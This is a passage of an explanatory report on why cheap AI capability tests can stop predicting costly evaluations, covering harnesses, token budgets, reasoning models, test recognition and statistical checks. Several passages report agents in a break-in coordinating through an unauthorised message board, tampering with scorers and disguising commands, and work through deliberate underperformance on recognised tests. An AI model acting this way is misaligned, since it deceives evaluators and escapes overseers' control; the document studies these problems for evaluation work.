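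### What changes when people judge the work

Both scales depend mostly on tests that a program can grade. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring than under algorithmic scoring.

In a review published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept in three open-source projects, to judge 296 patches by AI models. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches worked but were badly written, and others broke code that the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found that tests also reject correct solutions.

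METR's trials of developer productivity differ more from the automated tests. In the first, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. AI slowed these developers even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it completed about half of METR's hour-long tasks.

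The second trial began in August 2025 with newer models. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less time. METR distrusts these estimates because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understated the benefit.

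The two trials suggest that AI's effect on developers changed between early and late 2025, but they can't support a calibration from time horizons to productivity, because they provide only two results, both for mixtures of models, and the selection of tasks became less random as the models improved. Improving models give evaluators more reason to run such trials, but can also make the trials harder to run.

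METR's latest evaluations include more work that needs human judges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented them on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

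Epoch AI found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), who is not the Hong of the laboratory trial, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A high position on the index therefore doesn't establish that a model can do a particular job. Because every model fell below the standard, this result alone can't show whether the index ranks them correctly.

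### From the index to real research tasks

Some analysts use the ECI to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. This method converts benchmark scores to an ECI score, then converts that score to a time horizon.

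Naam compared these estimates with data from inside AI companies. At OpenAI, agents could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 percent success, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. The estimates from the ECI were roughly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six hours for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors who don't know the project. Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three to four. The rest may come from messier tasks and from goals that no program can check.

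Naam argues that the gap is also growing, which would make forecasts from the index less accurate with each generation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. It estimates how often agents completed real research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. The last two rows of this table apply METR's formula to those estimates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale.

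| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. The 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Naam's claim that real work is falling behind the benchmarks therefore seems right for tasks that agents must complete reliably, but much less so where success half the time is enough.

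The 80 percent figures are more speculative because they require extrapolating from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes, with only two points to fix each curve. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If the mix of tasks changed between March and October, some of the improvement could come from the tasks rather than the agents.

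## Changes in system design that break the calibration

A new model can do better than its predecessors on both the cheap test and the costly one without harming the calibration. Forecasts go wrong when a design change raises one result more than the other, as the hypothetical laboratory tool did in the five-model example. Since 2024, developers have changed how models reason, what software surrounds them, how long they run and how many of them work together. Models also now do work they used to advise people on, and have become good at distinguishing tests from real use.

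### Reasoning models and the compute trigger

Training compute used to be the easiest indicator to obtain that a new model might be dangerous, because a developer knows it before running any test. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and that models trained with more compute tend to be better.

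Anthropic used a refined version of this relation to decide when a model needed thorough testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff compared each new model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. They ran a new comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month, if either of two conditions held:

- on automated tests in risky areas, the model had gained at least a factor of four in "Effective Compute";
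- six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and other elicitation had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

Effective Compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more calculations. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its Effective Compute is four times the old model's, even if its training used no more calculations.

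Around September 2024, developers found effective ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Until then, most had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as on the post-training that follows. Reasoning models get their extra ability from post-training and from the computation they do while answering. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it says the figure varies with the benchmark.

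Suppose a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $200,000 on post-training. Raising the post-training budget to $2 million for reasoning adds only 9 percent to the total, but by Epoch AI's estimate the model then performs like one with about $200 million of pre-training. A trigger that counts raw compute would register only the 9 percent increase and so greatly understate the gain.

Real models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Most of the leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon in METR's January 2026 figures was 17 times that of the first GPT-4. A trigger set at four times GPT-4's raw training compute would not have fired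 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic's rule was less exposed because it counted test performance. But the company planned to track Effective Compute during pre-training, before any reasoning training. The six-month condition was meant to catch later gains, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no metric for their size. Four months of rapid progress in reasoning therefore counted the same as four months of small improvements. This was a gap in the rule, but it isn't evidence that a dangerous model went undetected.

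Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer uses a compute multiple to trigger an assessment. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy's change log doesn't say whether reasoning models prompted the change. Anthropic can now take any source of ability into account, but it puts no number on "significantly", so it is harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic is following the policy. It had already dropped a sixfold safety buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a buffer should be.

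Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed attempts to predict large models' task performance from smaller models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The results closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that anyone forecasting a model's abilities must also track changes in architecture, data quality and training methods, which they thought might be feasible if developers had to report them honestly.

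Evaluators could not have found the error from a compute figure alone, but almost any capability test would have revealed it, because reasoning models also score higher on those tests. Raw compute may become a better guide again. Epoch AI expected training compute to resume its growth, because once reasoning training takes up much of the compute budget, tripling it nearly triples the total. But evaluators would have to fit a new relation, since models from before 2024 got their ability from a different mix of training.

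### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. The score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported results for the same model in two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

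| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

No single correction converts Standard harness scores into Provider Adapter harness scores, because the reasoning setting of a model strongly affects the former and hardly affects the latter. The best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, a difference of 37 points. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Runs with the adapter were also cheaper. At the "high" setting, a run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $41,000 without it.

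No one could have told from the 62.7 percent alone whether the model or the harness was holding the score down. Reading the transcripts can help, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff noticed that the model thought at length about every action and seemed to work out the game afresh each time. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after each move and deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

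OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and in selling the interface that produced them. But ARC Prize's own results for Astra have since supported OpenAI's main point, that scores under the harness greatly understated ability.

Using Sol's results to correct Astra's would have produced a forecast about 12 points too low. Sol gained 25 points, and adding these to Astra's 62.7 percent gives 88 percent. Shifting Astra's log-odds by the same amount as Sol's gives 87 percent. The actual result was 99.9 percent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used the public games and its own harness, whereas ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set. But it suggests that a harness correction, like the calibration it is meant to repair, can go out of date within one generation.

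Mixing harnesses causes the opposite error. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

ARC Prize now reports both results. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between developers, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. An evaluator with an old calibration needs the Standard result to match the conditions under which the older models were tested. To rule out a dangerous capability, the evaluator needs the adapter result, since an attacker will use whichever harness works best. PACE's 14 models all ran in a single harness, so its fitted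 relation doesn't capture the effect of changing the harness.

Even a fixed harness may not keep conditions constant if it lets models build their own tools, because a weaker model could build much less. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the model could run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote software, including search algorithms and programs that read the board. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

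### Larger budgets and many agents

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, and a score at one limit may be a poor predictor of the score at another. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token limit. AISI found that about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. At its usual limit of 2.5 million, AISI would record all of these tasks as failures.

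The effect also appears outside hacking. On two sets of software tasks, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25 percent. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a gain of about 22 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with budgets of up to five million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. If newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, a fixed token limit will understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. The calibration would then drift even though every model was tested under identical conditions.

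AISI has a reason besides comparability to keep the limit. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The anchor from the costly test may also be too low, because AISI found that models on its cyber ranges were still making progress at 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tried.

Repeated attempts can reveal a difference between two models that look the same. In this invented example, both models score 2 percent on 100 tasks with one attempt per task.

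| | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% on every task | About 64 |
| Model B | 100% on two tasks, 0% on the rest | 2 |

A calibration that uses the single-attempt score would give both models the same forecast. But an attacker who can make 50 attempts would find model A far more useful. To detect the difference, evaluators would have to repeat the cheap test with more attempts or more tokens and check whether the score is still rising when they stop.

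*The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, also finds that the usual single run understates what people could already achieve. It calculates how much they could gain by sampling several answers and choosing the best model for each question. In practice, someone also has to recognise the right answer, and the paper leaves the cost and errors of doing so to later work. Extra attempts are probably more valuable in hacking than in biology, because an agent can often tell at once that it has broken into a computer, while a novice with 50 suggested procedures might need weeks in a laboratory to find the one that works.

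Agents working together can exceed any single agent's budget. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. One agent handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget.

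A test of a single agent doesn't measure what a group of agents can do when they share discoveries. If agents can communicate, a token limit for each one no longer limits the total effort that goes into a task, and ten runs are no longer ten independent attempts. The incident wasn't a controlled comparison between one agent and many, so it can't show how large the error is.

### From adviser to actor

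An uplift ratio depends on the people in the trial as well as the model. A novice is limited by how well they can ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. If an agent does the work itself, its limits replace the novice's.

Suppose a task requires knowing the right procedure and then carrying it out. Model X knows the procedure in 60 percent of cases and model Y in 80 percent. Novices carry it out correctly half the time, so 30 percent of them succeed with X and 40 percent with Y. A line through these results predicts 45 percent for model Z, which knows the procedure in 90 percent of cases. But if Z controls automated equipment that carries out the procedure correctly 90 percent of the time, the actual success rate is 81 percent. The exam measures only knowledge, so Z's score is the same with or without the equipment.

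The computer-based biology study comes closest to measuring the effect of removing the person. Models working alone scored higher than novices using them on some written tests and lower on another. Removing the person can therefore raise or lower a written score, but the study doesn't show what would happen in a laboratory.

AI tools slowed experienced developers in METR's first productivity trial, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, could complete many of METR's tasks on its own. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and people were different. But calibrating a coding benchmark against the productivity trial would have revealed little about what the model could do alone.

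The switch also weakens the prerequisite argument, in which a model that fails an easier test must also fail at the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can potentially justify this argument for misuse by people, if they understand the possible routes to harm as well as an attacker would. They don't see how to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might succeed by a route that requires none of the skills in the test. They didn't test this with an experiment, but the misconfigured router on AISI's Zero Energy range shows that even careful designers can leave open a route they hadn't planned.

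Developers have begun to define some dangers in terms of replacing people. Anthropic still has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a trial with novices is a reasonable anchor for it. For novel weapons, the threshold is now a model that can "functionally substitute for" scarce expertise, meaning that a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A trial with novices includes neither the team nor the specialist, so it can't anchor this threshold, however well an exam predicts the trial's results.

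An uplift ratio is even less suited to the threshold for automated research. One of the two ways to meet that threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the models did replace them, there would be no assisted people whose performance could go into the ratio.

### Models that recognise a test

A calibration depends on the assumption that a model performs in a test as it would in use. That assumption becomes doubtful if the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental OpenAI training run.

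A year later, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluation transcripts from real use. The leading models performed well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave transcripts an average probability above 83 percent of coming from an evaluation.

The model's answer depends heavily on the question. For tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 gave a score of at most 0.05 when asked about the motivation behind the transcript, but over 0.89 when asked about its origin. The task can look like real work even when the model recognises where it came from. Because the scores depend so much on the question, it is risky to treat the 2025 and 2026 figures as points on one trend. Recognising a transcript when asked is also different from noticing a test unprompted and acting on it.

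Awareness of being scored can raise a model's capability scores if the model looks for ways to cheat. METR had to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as unreliable for this reason. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the Hugging Face attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate by altering the programs they had to attack and disguising the commands they ran.

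Awareness could also lower scores if models sandbag. How often this happens in capability tests, and how much it lowers scores, is an open question, but arithmetic gives a limit under favourable assumptions. Suppose a model can do 60 percent of the tasks and deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. It scores about 59 percent if it recognises 2 percent of the tests, and about 48 percent if it recognises 20.6 percent. With an illustrative warning threshold of 50 percent, this rise in awareness would turn a correct warning into a miss.

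The 11-point error is a worst case only if the researchers have detected every case in which the model recognised a test. A model that recognised nearly every test could hide nearly all its ability. The cheap score alone can't reveal this, because a score of 48 percent could mean that the model couldn't do the other tasks or that it chose not to.

The error may also be larger on the cheap test than on the costly one. A multiple-choice exam is easy to recognise as a test, but a novice asking for help in a laboratory trial may look like any other user. A model that underperformed only on obvious tests would score low on the exam but still give the novice good advice. Anthropic states in its current policy that it can't guarantee low risk from misaligned models, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

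### Relations that survived

Some relations have held up well despite these changes, mostly because benchmarks partly measure the same general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues, who collected scores on seven benchmarks for each of 77 models. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers that captured the main differences between models. An S-shaped curve fitted to these numbers predicted performance on more complex tasks outside the original seven, including some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. These predictions were more accurate than those based on training compute or model size.

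Later results suggest that such relations still held after reasoning models arrived. BenchPress was more accurate for reasoning models than for other models, but its errors when predicting forward in time were too large for its predictions to rule out a danger.

These relations held even though the compute trigger failed, and the two results are consistent. Reasoning training raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so the relation between two benchmarks can stay much the same. It hardly changes raw training compute, so the relation between compute and every benchmark shifts. Evaluators should therefore trust a relation between two measures of performance more than a relation between a training input and performance.

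It is less clear whether one number for general ability is enough. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which measure economically useful work. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance, then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Several factors predicted the economic scores better than a single general index when Zhu used linear methods, which fitted best, but the single index did better with methods based on decision trees. Someone calibrating a test of professional work should therefore try both the single index and several factors, since the index alone may leave out something useful.

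The upper end of a relation is more useful than its middle for ruling out a danger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper end, the high scores that models can reach after post-training, and studies how stable it is over time.

The same paper cites earlier work showing that training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is. If developers train models for two popular benchmarks at once, scores on both will keep rising together, and the relation between them will pass every back-test. Nobody trains a model this way on the results of an eight-week laboratory trial, so the success of relations between benchmarks is weaker evidence for a calibration anchored to such a trial.

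## How to check that a calibration still holds

The laboratory tool in the five-model example broke the calibration without changing the old data. Evaluators therefore need new evidence to check whether a calibration still holds. Some checks require a new costly result. Others use only the cheap test, so they can show that something has changed but not how wrong the forecast has become.

### Record the forecast before the costly result arrives

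Evaluators can use any costly test they already plan to run as a forward-in-time test of the calibration. Before it starts, they write down the new model's cheap score, the fitted relation, the prediction interval and the result that would count as a failure. They also record the versions of both tests, the harness and the token budget. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asks for these details in any dated forecast about AI. When the costly result arrives, evaluators compare it with the interval before refitting anything.

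A written forecast stops evaluators from choosing afterwards whichever version of the cheap test predicted best. Apollo Research acknowledged that its own back-test had this advantage of hindsight. Evaluators should also decide in advance which models to include. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked their 27 models by release date and number of available scores, before looking at any errors.

In May 2024, for example, Ruan and colleagues published fitted curves in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and promised to report four months later how well the curves had predicted new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found the predictions accurate. But this test came just before a major design change, as developers only began to train reasoning models at about that time.

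Evaluators without recorded forecasts can simulate them with old data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers or a summary of scores on several benchmarks.

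| Intermediate measure | Error when starting from release date | Error when starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Rating from people's votes | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Every line from date or compute to an intermediate measure had an R-squared above 0.91, yet the full method's root-mean-square forward error for the leading models ranged from 8 to 20 points. With so few leading models, some of that difference may be chance, but a high R-squared didn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

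A relation can also hold for one task but not another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fitted the upper limit of performance on older models and checked it on newer ones. The limits were comparatively stable for four of six tasks, so evaluators need to check the relation on newer models for each task they want to predict.

A few successful forecasts are weak evidence that a calibration still holds. If its 95 percent intervals now contain only 70 percent of new results, five results in a row will still fall inside them about one time in six. A single narrow miss doesn't prove that a calibration has broken either, because even a sound one has a 40 percent chance of at least one miss in ten forecasts.

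Forward tests can detect only changes that have already affected a tested model, so they miss the effect of a design first used in the next model.

### Repeat the costly test on a new system

In a spot check, evaluators run the costly test on a new system to check the calibration. In the five-model example, a cheap score of 45 gave a forecast uplift ratio of 1.56, with a prediction interval of 1.34 to 1.78. If a trial of the system with the laboratory tool gives a ratio of 2.16, well outside that interval, evaluators should stop using the calibration for systems with that tool.

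Real trials rarely give such clear results. Suppose that 54 of 100 participants succeed with the system and 25 of 100 succeed without it. The ratio is 2.16, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.2, which includes the forecast of 1.56.

The original prediction interval, 1.34 to 1.78, is valid only if the new trial is as precise as the old ones, and the invented trials were implausibly precise. With 100 people per group, a system that followed the line perfectly would fall outside that interval about half the time. To avoid these false failures, evaluators have to add the new trial's noise to the interval, which widens it to about 1.0 to 2.4. The wider interval includes the result of 2.16, and a system whose true ratio is 2.16 would fail this check in fewer than a third of trials.

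The trial would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants altogether. Evaluators could gain precision by measuring an outcome that more people achieve, such as growing cells, but they would then need a calibration for that outcome.

A spot check should therefore have three possible results. If 2.0 is the dangerous level, a system passes only if the trial's whole interval lies below 2.0 and the result agrees with the forecast. It fails if the result is outside the widened prediction interval. Any other result, including that of the trial above, is inconclusive, and evaluators shouldn't count it as a pass.

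A spot check can reveal any kind of failure that affects the result of the costlier evaluation, even one nobody had anticipated. But it covers only the system tested, and it doesn't identify the cause. Finding the cause would require running the trial again without the tool.

### Run the old and new versions of a test on the same models

Test designers often have to replace a test because models have become too good at it or some of its questions are faulty. Evaluators can keep the old calibration only if they know how scores on the new version correspond to scores on the old one. To find out, they can do an overlap run, in which they test the same model on both versions under the same conditions.

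Evaluators can estimate a constant difference between the old and new versions from one model. If it scores 60 on the old version and 50 on the new one, they might add ten points to every new score. But to find out whether the difference is constant, they need several models whose scores span the whole range.

Costa checked whether a single factor converts time horizons on METR's old suite into horizons on the new one, using seven models with horizons on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so no single factor works. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21 (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39), whereas a constant factor would give a slope of 1.

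The answer can depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa also compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests a constant shift, but 1.31 in percentages. Evaluators should choose the scale before seeing the results and use the same one in the calibration.

With six or seven shared models, Costa could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25 percent or more. He estimates that evaluators would need 23 to 31 shared models to detect a difference of 10 percent. He recommends a permanent panel of open-weight models for such comparisons, because developers can't withdraw these models once people have downloaded them.

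Two versions of a test can also share questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that two versions of a public leaderboard share some BIG-Bench tasks, and suggests holding the difficulty of these tasks constant to put both versions on one scale. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), shared questions that evaluators use only to align the two scales need to be stable in difficulty as a group, but not individually.

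If an AI judge grades the cheap test, updating the judge has the same effect as changing the test. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that evaluators set aside some answers that people have graded and give one of them to the judge at regular intervals. The answers and the human grades never change, so any lasting change in the judge's scores must come from the judge. This check wouldn't detect a judge that grades old answers as before but misjudges a new model's better ones.

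Overlap runs show whether two versions of one test agree, but not whether the cheap test still predicts the costly one. If a new tool raised uplift without affecting either version, the two versions would still agree perfectly.

### Look for questions that have become easier or harder

A total score can stay on trend while individual questions change. Educational testers look for such questions using a method called differential item functioning. A question functions differently for two groups if people of equal ability in each group have different chances of answering it correctly. Here the groups are the calibration models and the newer models.

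1. Evaluators choose reference questions that they believe have kept their difficulty, and use them to estimate each model's ability.
2. For each question, they compare how often old and new models of equal ability answer correctly.
3. They flag the questions with large differences, remove them from the reference set and repeat the analysis.
4. They recalculate the cheap scores without the flagged questions and check whether the forecast changes.

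In this invented example, the newer models are more able, and their log-odds of success on an unchanged question are one unit higher.

| Question | Correct, old models | Correct, new models | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 50% | +1 |
| B | 50% | 73% | +1 |
| C | 50% | 95% | +3 |
| D | 73% | 73% | 0 |

Question C has become easier relative to A and B, perhaps because it leaked into the training data. Question D has become harder, perhaps because the new models refuse to answer it. The average rises from 50 to 73 percent. It would have risen to 71 percent if all four questions had behaved like A and B, so both changes are hard to detect from the average.

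These methods are still new to AI. In May 2025, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* described their use for comparing families of models as "still nascent". Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, have since applied them to five families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. They used models from half of the owners to find questions that favoured some families over others at equal ability. They then scored the other owners' models on the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families.

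The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places. When Zheng and Yang kept a random half of the questions instead, only 11 to 25 percent of these pairs changed places. On the fifth benchmark, about a third changed places either way. A calibration that covers a wide range of ability can probably tolerate this much disagreement between questions, but it is too much for a decision that depends on a one-point difference.

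The shifts can be much larger between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. It flagged 32 percent of the MMLU questions it tested and 48 percent of those from MGSM, a mathematics benchmark. The chance of answering a flagged question correctly typically shifted by about 38 percentage points. Evaluators who translate a cheap test should therefore treat the translation as a new test.

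Neither study compared older models with newer ones, so evaluators would have to adapt the method. They would also need many models. Zheng and Yang compared rankings on 204 to 673 models per benchmark, whereas a developer may have run the costly evaluation on only three or four earlier models.

When evaluators have only two versions of one model to compare, they can instead ask each question many times. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the variation between repeated answers to identify the questions on which the model's answers have really changed. The paper cites an earlier finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023, although people were still using the same product.

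Patterns of answers can also reveal that a test result isn't genuine. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions in eight safety benchmarks using results from 192 models, and could detect simple forms of sandbagging and cases in which a provider had replaced the model behind its interface. For example, a model that fails many easy questions but answers hard ones correctly is unlike other models of its apparent ability. A model with information about the difficulties could avoid detection by failing the questions a weaker model would fail.

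The main weakness of question-level checks is that they detect only changes in a question's difficulty relative to the others. If every question leaked, all of them would become easier together, and the higher scores would look like greater ability. The checks would also miss the effect of the laboratory tool, which changes the trial's result without changing any exam answers.

### Repeat the cheap test with other harnesses and budgets

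Evaluators have to run the cheap test under the original conditions, because the calibration applies only to those. They can then repeat it with a larger token limit, more attempts and a better harness. They should also run this second version on the calibration models that are still available, and compare the gains.

Suppose an old model and a new one both score 45 under the original conditions, so the calibration gives them the same forecast. With ten times as many tokens, the old model scores 50 and the new one 65. The new model can evidently do more with extra resources, so if people in the costly test can use those resources, the new model's forecast is probably too low.

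A change of harness can make as much difference to a score as a new model generation. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness. The same model scored 62.2 percent with the best public harness they knew of.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* provides a way to tell whether a token limit is still holding a model back. It compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

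remaining growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Remaining growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For a model that scores 52 percent with five million tokens and 55 percent with ten million, it is about 10 points. The AISI researchers treat anything below one point as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off.

Some tests needed much larger token budgets than others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average, and newer models generally kept improving after the two oldest had levelled off. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

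This check can show that the original conditions now understate new models' abilities by more than they understated those of old models. It can't measure the effect of a harness that nobody has built yet, or of a tool that the model has no reason to use in the cheap test.

### Why a record without misses can mislead

Even good spot checks can mislead evaluators who run them only on models that the cheap test has flagged. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the cheap test flags seven of them and five harmless ones. Evaluators who check only those 12 can find the five false positives but not the three dangerous models that the test missed.

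| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test flags the system | 7 | 5 |
| Cheap test clears the system | 3 | 85 |

If evaluators give the costly test only to the 12 systems that the cheap test flagged, they will find seven dangerous systems. Their record will show five false alarms and no misses, although the cheap test missed three dangerous systems. If they rely on that record, they might raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and so cause more misses.

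Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* confirms that researchers overestimate how many cases the test catches if they leave out the unverified patients.

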